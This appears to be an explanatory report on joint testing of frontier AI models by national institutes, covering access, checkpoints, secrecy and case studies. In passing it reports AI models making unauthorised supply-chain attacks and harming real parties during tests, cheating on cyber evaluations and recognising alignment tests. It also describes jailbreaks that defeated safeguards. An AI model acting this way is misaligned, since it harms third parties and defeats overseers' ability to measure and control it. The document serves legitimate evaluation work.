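# Joint testing of one AI system by several countries, and what to do when the testers disagree

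## What joint testing is and who does it

Since 2023, several governments have set up public institutes to test the most capable AI models. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and "agents", which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An institute's staff give a model questions or tasks, record what it does, and usually publish part of their findings. In a joint test, two or more institutions agree on this work in advance, then compare or combine their results. British and American testers published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026.

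Two institutes can also test the same model without doing so jointly. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are Chinese open-weight models, meaning that their developers have published the trained parameters and anyone can run them. The American institute published its own assessments of both, which are listed by NIST, the US standards agency. The British institute studied the same two models separately, and UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that on cyber tasks they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Neither institute presents this as shared work, though their staff may well have talked, because the two have had an agreement to share research since April 2024. When two such studies disagree, a reader cannot easily tell whether the testers used different tasks, gave the model different tools or interpreted the answers differently. Agreeing beforehand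 on the protocol (the written test procedure) rules out some of these explanations.

Coordination also makes agreement between testers weaker evidence. Teams that work separately tend to make different mistakes, so they are less likely to agree on a wrong result than teams that run the same flawed tasks.

### Scores, verdicts and decisions

Most published tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do when testers try hard to bring it out. Testers call prompting and equipping the model for this purpose "elicitation". Testing safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, requires a different set-up. To compare US closed models with Kimi K3, British and American testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, so the scores don't show what an ordinary user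 could obtain. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore reports separately that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks.

A model also has tendencies, things it is inclined to do without being asked. In September 2026, UK AISI reported on simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tampered with the software supply chain without permission, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testers can't infer such tendencies from a model's capability, because a middling model might act this way more often than a very capable one.

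Any test produces a score, which the testers then have to interpret. Kimi K3 reached step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. From this and other results, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. This conclusion took judgement, and the testers listed some reasons for caution, including that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Whether Moonshot should go on to publish the model's weights, as it planned to do within four days, was a separate decision in which the institutes had no say.

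Members of Parliament have separated testing from deciding in much the same way. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, leaves it to the government, informed by research and answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. The first of the ten gaps the committee found in British arrangements is that nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Without a threshold (a limit, set in advance, that changes the verdict if crossed), two institutes running a joint test can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model is safe enough. France's institute, INESIA, has advised testers with limited resources to settle first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow where no government has said what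 it would do with a bad result.

### The Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a forum for the testing bodies of ten governments: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although Chinese companies develop several of the models that members test. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, when the forum was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members confirmed the present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became Network Coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

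The new name drops the word "safety", but it is less clear how the purpose has changed. The UK government now describes the purpose as reaching a common scientific view of advanced AI, along with methods accepted across borders for "measuring and evaluating the capabilities" of such systems. Read literally, this leaves out safeguards and tendencies, and certainly any common judgement on whether a model is safe, but members have read it more broadly. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 summary of what members agree on, includes the point that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures, so testers may need multilingual tests. Earlier work already tended to focus on method. UK AISI described an international joint exercise on AI agents in July 2025, five months before the name changed, as a way to advance methodologies.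 The new name probably describes members' existing work more accurately than the old one did.

Since then the Network has mainly produced guidance. Its first best-practice document, finished for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, covers how to define a test's purpose, elicit capability, keep logs and track down faults. It also covers how to make two tests comparable, both in the settings under which a model produces its answers and in the criteria testers use to score them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is intended for third-party evaluators. The guidance does not include a procedure for issuing a common verdict on a model.

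The two leading members also want different things from the Network. British ministers talk about trust, which they think people and businesses need before they will adopt AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that US participation should promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the US institute will keep advocating US interests in the discussions. These aims can coexist while the members are writing advice on logs and settings, but they would be harder to reconcile if the members had to reach a verdict on a particular company's model.

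### UK AISI and CAISI

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber attack, chemistry and biology. It also tests safeguards by attacking them, and studies whether models act against their users' intentions. It has agreements with the Americans and, since May 2026, with Australia's institute, and it made a joint statement with Germany in June 2026. It gets access to models through arrangements with developers. At the end of 2025 it described a new research partnership with Google DeepMind and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere.

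The American institute has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus more towards the potential of commercial AI, though it was still to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Most of the institute's published tests, including the one of Kimi K3, came out under the name CAISI.

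CAISI's mandate covers fewer technical subjects than UK AISI's but includes more political duties. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists among its duties representing US interests abroad, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and working for US dominance of international standards. This mandate therefore makes CAISI, UK AISI's partner in joint tests, also an advocate for the industry whose models it tests.

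### Reasons for and against testing together

The most obvious reason to test jointly is that few governments have the people to do it alone. In April 2026 UK AISI evaluated Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model able to exploit security weaknesses. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The UK can also learn from other countries. If safeguards work in English but fail in Korean or Swahili, testers in Seoul or Nairobi are more likely to notice than testers in London.

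Developers might also gain from joint testing. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each deal with both institutes. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes its agreements with the two, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) covers the American agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which let CAISI test models before and after release. A company that had to arrange access and answer technical questions for ten institutes, one after another, would have good reason to prefer a single exercise, though how much work this would save is so far a guess.

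Another hope is that governments will trust a result more readily if their own testers helped produce it, or at least know how others did. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of UK AISI, argued in December 2025 that because companies develop and deploy advanced AI globally, "our approach to evaluating them has to be global too". The argument is reasonable, but it supports shared methods more strongly than shared verdicts, because a government can trust another's measurements completely and still want to accept less risk.

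But negotiating a protocol with a foreign partner takes money, people and time, and the Network's open questions include what evaluators should prioritize when these are short. Working jointly can also delay results, while developers release models on their own schedule. Cooperation can be quick, as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared only a week after the model did. The testers managed this by using a selective set of cyber tests, and they called the results preliminary.

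In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. A legal duty to submit models for testing cannot explain the UK figure, because the UK had no such duty.

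Secrecy limits what partners can tell one another. A good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons contains material that its designers do not want to circulate, and if test questions leak, developers may train on them, even by accident. Canada's institute has argued that testers should be open about aims and methods but practise "selective disclosure", holding back sensitive datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. National rules can restrict sharing further. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the British government wants to use a cyber security bill to restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That would exclude Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, which belong to the Network. The restriction may not cover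 AI test results, but it suggests which countries the government is prepared to trust.

National interest is the hardest of these objections to resolve through test design. Suppose CAISI and a European partner found a serious fault in an American model, and the European side wanted to restrict the model. CAISI would have helped produce the evidence while under instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation. It has not yet faced this conflict in any published joint test.

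### Who can compel a developer

UK AISI and CAISI both need a developer's consent to get access to a model it has not released. Consent matters much less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in November 2026 that UK AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AI Minister Kanishka Narayan told developers in October that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control the risks, but there was no legal penalty for ignoring this appeal.

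In its 2024 election manifesto, the governing Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. No such law exists, and the closest measure is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the government tabled on 19 October 2026. Smith reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and penalise those that refuse, at least where a British energy company or data centre relies on the model. Telecompaper describes it much more modestly, as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Both could be accurate, because a broad enabling clause has little effect until ministers write regulations under it.

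A month later, the committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of its ten gaps. Then, on 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it passed a national law on frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Reynolds also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release.

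Unlike UK AISI and CAISI, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, under the EU's AI Act. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it itself, require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply only to the EU market, and the Commission's testing partners do not share them. If the three tested a model jointly, the Commission could act on its own interpretation of the shared scores, while the other two could only publish their interpretations or try to persuade the developer.

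## Giving every tester access to the same system

Institutes can compare their scores only if they tested the same system. This is easy to confirm with an open-weight model, because each tester has a copy of the file and can check that the copies match. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and testers usually send it questions over the internet, so they have to trust the developer about which model is answering.

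### How one model becomes several

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may keep changing the model until release or after it. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer checkpoint. UK AISI found that the newer checkpoint was stronger at cyber attack and was the first to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. If another country had tested only the older checkpoint, the two institutes would have published different but correct results for "Mythos Preview".

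Testers can get different results from the same underlying model if they use different settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports tests by the company and by outsiders, includes a multiple-choice test on the practical know-how behind biological weapons. Experts scored 80%. GPT-5.5 scored lower, while GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model run with extra computing power so that it works along several lines at once, scored 81.67%. The margin is small, and OpenAI had not made 80% a condition of release, but two testers using these different settings would have disagreed about whether the model matched the experts.

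The card also describes what OpenAI supplied to several outside testers before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026:

| Tester | Subject | What OpenAI supplied |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cyber attack | A "representative launch checkpoint" and a version that refuses less |
| CAISI | Cyber attack and biology | A "representative launch checkpoint" and, for each subject, a version that refuses less |
| SecureBio, a nonprofit | Biology | Two pre-release checkpoints, with filters for biological content switched off |
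| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI | Deception and sabotage | A representative checkpoint of the final model |

OpenAI uses the same words for what it gave the British and the Americans, which suggests but doesn't establish that both got the same file. SecureBio tested checkpoints that differed slightly from the model OpenAI released, and planned to repeat its tests on the released model. A developer could remove most of these doubts by giving every tester an identifier for the exact version that produced each answer and promising not to change that version during the test.

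### What else each tester needs

Testers also need to have the same safeguards on or off, and "safeguards off" can mean several things. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse harmful requests. Outside the model, one program detects whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, and another decides whether to block the answer. SecureBio worked with the biological filters off, but on one test the model itself refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. The versions that refuse less avoid this problem, though each differs slightly from the model the public uses. In its hands-on cyber work, CAISI used the launch version and switched to one that refuses less when it met refusals.

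Unequal allowances can also produce different scores. UK AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 50 million tokens (short chunks of text) on each attempt at a narrow cyber task, and up to 100 million on a cyber range. Performance was still improving at those limits, so a partner with a smaller allowance would probably have reported lower scores. The number of attempts also affects the score. On UK AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% with one attempt at each task and 90.5% with five.

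If scores differ even when every tester has the same system, the partners need complete logs to find out why. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score may count cheating as success, and testers can tell only by reading what the model did. The developer's own records could also help, for instance by showing whether a filter had blocked an answer. Some developers already share more than the model. In September 2025 UK AISI said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

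Time before release is harder to equalise, because testers want both plenty of time and the finished model. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, two weeks before release, on checkpoints that were not quite final. If it had waited for the final version, it would have had less time. Testers could do most of their work on an early version and repeat a small part on the final one, but the developer would have to leave a few days for this. A government that gets the model only after another has finished testing it has even less time, and may get a different checkpoint.

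Finally, testers need a secure place to work. During one of UK AISI's routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. On 1 October 2026 it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, have studied the wider problem. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* gives their central finding that access varies enormously between countries, companies and bilateral agreements, with no common framework. Each additional tester is another place from which someone might steal secrets or an agent might escape. Giving all ten members of the Network equal access would therefore require them all to meet a common security standard.

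### The safeguards UK AISI could not check

UK AISI also attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before the model's release. According to OpenAI, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing safeguards that works across many requests. The jailbreak elicited prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including when the model was working as an agent over several turns.

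OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a "configuration issue" in the version it gave UK AISI kept the institute from verifying that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI does not say in the card what the issue was. It released the model on 23 April without that verification, and said it remained committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards.

OpenAI did have other evidence, from separate campaigns in which outside experts attacked the model. It reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified from those campaigns, but it does not report whether they also blocked UK AISI's method. UK AISI's last result in the card is therefore that experts broke an earlier version in six hours. In a joint test, a fault like this could easily cause a false disagreement. If one institute received a working configuration and its partner a faulty one, they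 could reach different verdicts on the safeguards without either knowing why.

### The hold on British testing

Governments can also affect who gets a model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August, and that talks on next steps were under way. Officials invite companies to take part, and the tests are supposed to happen before wide release.

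In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. Anthropic said only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

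Early reports describe a request to wait for an American review, though later coverage called it an order or a ban. Anthropic appeared to comply. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI's response is less clear, and the company declined to comment.

A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. The developers are American, and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This is a serious argument, because a model that finds unknown weaknesses in software is useful to attackers, and a government would naturally want to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. But it doesn't explain why the Americans could not test alongside a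 close ally that already had an agreement with them. The claim about existing policy is also hard to check. Both institutes received GPT-5.5 before its release, but OpenAI does not say which got it first.

Britain held that UK AISI should keep the early access it had by voluntary agreement. The institute had argued in 2024 that state testers can use their national security expertise to assess risks that other testers would miss. That argument supports American testing as much as British testing, but each government knows its own weak points best. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model, while AI Minister Kanishka Narayan privately lobbied Washington.

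On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, summarises the report as saying that the reversal restores UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The more cautious Reuters account, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), says that American developers can give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The two accounts differ because a developer that is permitted to share a model is not obliged to do so.

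It isn't clear from the public record whether early access has resumed. By 25 November, UK AISI had published no pre-release test of a model launched since the reversal. This is only weak evidence that access hasn't resumed, because the institute doesn't publish everything it does and results can take weeks. The institute also continued some work on American models during the hold, and published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September.

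The two governments still disagreed about regulation. Narayan was preparing to say that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump had argued that they largely should be. The episode also showed the limits of agreements between companies and institutes, including those that Microsoft, Google and xAI had made earlier in 2026. Washington could ask those companies to wait too, and UK AISI has no treaty right of access like the one nuclear inspectors have.

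### The withheld American framework

The official may have meant the August framework by "our policy", but outsiders can't tell because the administration has kept the framework's text secret. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the text in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products, without oversight from Congress. The administration calls the process voluntary, and the text might show which description is more accurate.

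In mid-September the government released 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026), a critic of the AI industry, thought the records disclosed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the framework's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for all of these arrangements. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused on 30 October, despite an agreement it had made with the group in September.

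The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, information covered by other secrecy laws, and privileged internal discussions.

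Suppose an American review under this framework found a model acceptable and British testers then found it unacceptable. To work out why, the British testers would need to know which checkpoint the Americans had used, how they had set it up and what result would have counted as a failure. Without these details, they could run their own tests but not check the American ones. They also couldn't be sure that the Americans had looked at the same risk, since the framework reportedly concerns hacking and UK AISI also tests for help with biological weapons.

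The US government may have shown the text to allies in confidence, in which case the secrecy would mostly affect the public and other countries. But Protect Democracy also asked for the list of "trusted partners", so members of the Network can't tell from public documents which of them are on it.

### What testers can share

Canada's institute makes the fullest public case for openness with exceptions in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the Canadian department responsible for innovation. The paper proposes that testers be as transparent as possible by default. They should at least report the test's aims and methods, which model and settings they used, how uncertain their results are, and any conflict of interest. If a judge model graded the answers, they should also disclose its version and instructions, and how far humans checked its grading.

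Some datasets, such as detailed questions and answers on making weapons, are too dangerous to publish. The Canadians suggest that testers instead describe how they built and validated these datasets, perhaps with invented examples. Testers could share details of jailbreaks securely with the developer or other Network members, but not with the public.

Testers need to protect harmless test items too, since developers may train on them. ISED argues that holding back a few questions is not enough, because a developer can use the published ones to generate many similar questions to train on. Testers would have to withhold a large share of the questions, and they have not agreed on the size of that share.

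A developer needs the details of a successful attack to fix the weakness, but sharing them can make a retest misleading. The developer can block that particular attack and leave similar ones open, in which case repeating the same test will make the safeguards look better than they are. In a joint test, partner institutes could each keep some attacks to themselves for the retest. They would then have less to compare, but the developer could not prepare for every attack.

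The GPT-5.5 system card discloses much more about UK AISI's cyber tests than about CAISI's biology tests. For the cyber tests, OpenAI gives scores, margins of error, numbers of attempts and token limits. For the biology tests, it gives only the conclusion that they "did not indicate a broad increase" in capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 that does not refuse. CAISI worked on these tests with other parts of the US government, and there may be good reasons to keep the scenarios secret. But a foreign institute couldn't tell from that conclusion how hard the tests were, or whether its own results conflicted with CAISI's. Under the Canadian scheme, CAISI could give trusted partners the details and the public at least a description of the method.

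### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a common objection in its title, and the GPT-5.5 tests support it. UK AISI had experienced staff, a cooperative developer and access to a model, but it still could not find out whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI also supplied the malicious queries for UK AISI's jailbreak test. This hardly matters here because the safeguards failed on every query, but if they had passed, readers could fairly have asked whether OpenAI had prepared for those queries.

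Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, meaning deliberately score badly when it had a reason to, and found that it did not. In 52% of cases in one of these tests, however, the model showed moderate or strong signs of recognising that its alignment was being tested, and it sometimes named the kind of test. It might therefore not behave as well in situations it believes are real. More access to the same model would not by itself have resolved this uncertainty.

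But without access, testers would have had no jailbreak to report, and OpenAI would have had no reason to make the fixes that followed. UK AISI had no comparable chance with Mythos 5.1 before its launch. The objection therefore supports better terms of access rather than less access. Those terms could require the developer to confirm that the supplied version works, let testers choose their own attacks, and reserve a few days before release for a retest. The retest would probably be the hardest to obtain, because a serious fault found then would put pressure on the developer to delay its launch.

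## Dividing the work among the institutes

Institutes with access to the same model still have to decide who does what. They can all run the same test, or each can test for a different risk. One institute can run all the tests while the others translate the questions and grade the answers. Two institutes can also publish a single assessment under both names, however they split the work. Published joint tests often mix these designs, so readers have to work out which parts of a result a second institute checked.

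### What each design can show

Having several institutes run the same test is the most direct way to find out whether the score depends on who runs it. If three institutes follow one protocol and get similar scores, their computers, software and staff probably made little difference. But any flaw in the tasks would affect all three scores, and the institutes would have done the work three times to learn about one risk.

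If each institute tests for a different risk, they cover more risks in the same time, and each can work on the subject it knows best. But no institute checks another's results, and if one loses access to the model, its risk goes untested. This could happen to UK AISI, which relies on companies' goodwill for access, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

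When one institute runs the test for everyone, differences in the results can't come from differences in hosting or settings. Countries with few engineers can still contribute people who know a language or a subject. But a mistake by that institute affects everyone's results, and the others may not notice it from the answers alone.

A single assessment published jointly by two institutes is easy to use and commits both to the same wording. It can also hide which institute ran each test and whether they disagreed during the work.

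### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called, together tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. Four weeks after the release, they published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which describes their work as "separate but complementary tests". The news service MLex put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), and described the testing as parallel. That description is fair because each institute ran its own tasks, though they helped each other with methods and with interpreting the results.

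The institutes tested Claude's abilities in biology, cyber attack, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. In biology, US AISI used public multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, and Claude mostly scored well below human experts. With software for handling DNA and protein sequences, Claude did slightly better than the experts on questions about those sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings, so outsiders can't tell whether it agreed.

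Both institutes got past Claude's safeguards. US AISI did so in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and UK AISI did so routinely with a mix of public and privately developed ones. This is better evidence than a repeat of one test would have been, because the attacks were partly different. The institutes' software results are harder to combine because they used different measures. US AISI gave Claude an average of 57% on a scale where 100% is the most that humans had improved a machine-learning model, while UK AISI found that Claude completed 66% of a set of software engineering tasks.

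The second test, of OpenAI's o1, followed the same pattern. OpenAI released the model on 5 December 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December. This time they did not test safeguards, and the early version they tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one. Experts from the National Security Agency and three other US government bodies helped US AISI with the cyber attack and biology tests. Again, only US AISI published biology results. The early version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

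The cyber results show how much a joint finding can depend on the choice of tasks. Both institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. US AISI used 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. The British scores below are for "apprentice" tasks, set at the skill level of someone with one to three years of professional experience.

| Model and date of report | US AISI, public tasks | UK AISI, apprentice tasks |
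|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | 32.5% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, December 2024 | 35% | 46% |
| o1, December 2024 | 45% | 36% |

In the institutes' December results, o1 beat Claude on the American tasks but lost to it on the British ones. The institutes did not treat this as a contradiction, and they were probably right. o1 solved three cryptography tasks that no other tested model solved, so an American set with less cryptography would have shown a smaller lead. Each American score also has a standard error of about eight points. UK AISI had only 13 or 14 apprentice tasks, so a single task changes its score by about seven points, and it judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best earlier models. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give the model's apprentice score as 46% in a summary and 36% in the results. The announcement also has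 36%, so 46% is probably a mistake.

The institutes gave their findings to Anthropic and OpenAI before each release, and to the public afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), dated the day of the release, says that the institutes had tested a version of o1 but that their evaluations were "not included in this report". OpenAI's customers had to wait nearly two weeks for the results. The institutes' announcements do not mention any change that either company made in response to the findings. The institutes also declined to give a verdict, and their technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tells readers not to take the results as an indication of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release".

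### The Network's second exercise

In its second joint exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, the Network mostly had one member run the tests while the others translated and graded. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that Singapore and Japan led a part on whether safeguards hold up across languages, and the UK led a part on cyber attack. The language tests covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

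*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the language tests. The members started with about 700 existing prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. They produced more than 6,000 new translations, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. Singapore put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and had a third model, the judge model, grade the answers. People in each country then graded the answers in languages they knew. Canada took Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, for example, and Kenya took Kiswahili. Where a person and the judge model disagreed, the person's grade counted.

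Japan and Australia also repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

On average, the graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, and the members did not disclose which model was which. Safeguards generally worked a little less well in other languages than in English, though every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in their best other language.

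The exercise also tested the judge model, which did badly in some languages. Its grades differed from human graders' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway, which the judge model accepted because of the warning. In Japan's published count, which covered 400 prompts put to each of two models, the graders rejected 111 answers, and the judge model had accepted 59 of these. It rejected no answers that the graders had accepted, so someone relying on it alone would have thought both models considerably safer than the graders did. This bias may not hold in other languages, since in Kiswahili the judge model also rejected some answers that people accepted.

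The human grades also had weaknesses. Most languages had few graders, who marked answers from a single run. The Japanese team noted that graders could see which model had answered and what grade the judge model had given. Seeing that grade probably pulled some human grades towards it, so the true disagreement between humans and the judge model was probably larger than measured.

Dividing the grading by country also revealed problems that a central team might have missed. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which was supposed to be under copyright, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless under Canadian law. The Malay translators had translated "forge", as in forging handwriting, as a neutral word for copying, which changed the request.

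Differences between languages can also come from the local graders rather than the model. The English and French versions of one answer described similar ways to disable copyright protection, but only the French grader thought they were detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers. Most of the language gap therefore seems to be real, but graders could still account for a small difference between two languages.

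For the cyber part, UK AISI ran Mistral Large on the same 40 public challenges that US AISI had used and on a private French set of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated tasks, and other members studied the logs using Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. The members had agreed on the prompts beforehand, which saved time compared with the Network's pilot exercise in November 2024. In its Paris summary, the Network gave no cyber scores and warned readers not to use either part to judge whether a model was unsafe or fit for release. Singapore again ran the main tests in the third exercise, using two judge models instead of one, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

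### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published a single assessment of Kimi K3 with one set of findings. They call themselves "UK AISI / CAISI" throughout, so a reader can't tell which institute ran which test. They used a selective set of cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not describe. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the institutes presumably had to use the model on computers they did not control.

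One of the tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known weakness in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the testers record how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not complete the attack on any task, so its score must reflect partial progress. A complete attack lets the attacker run any code they choose on the target, and the leading models achieved this on 20 tasks on average.

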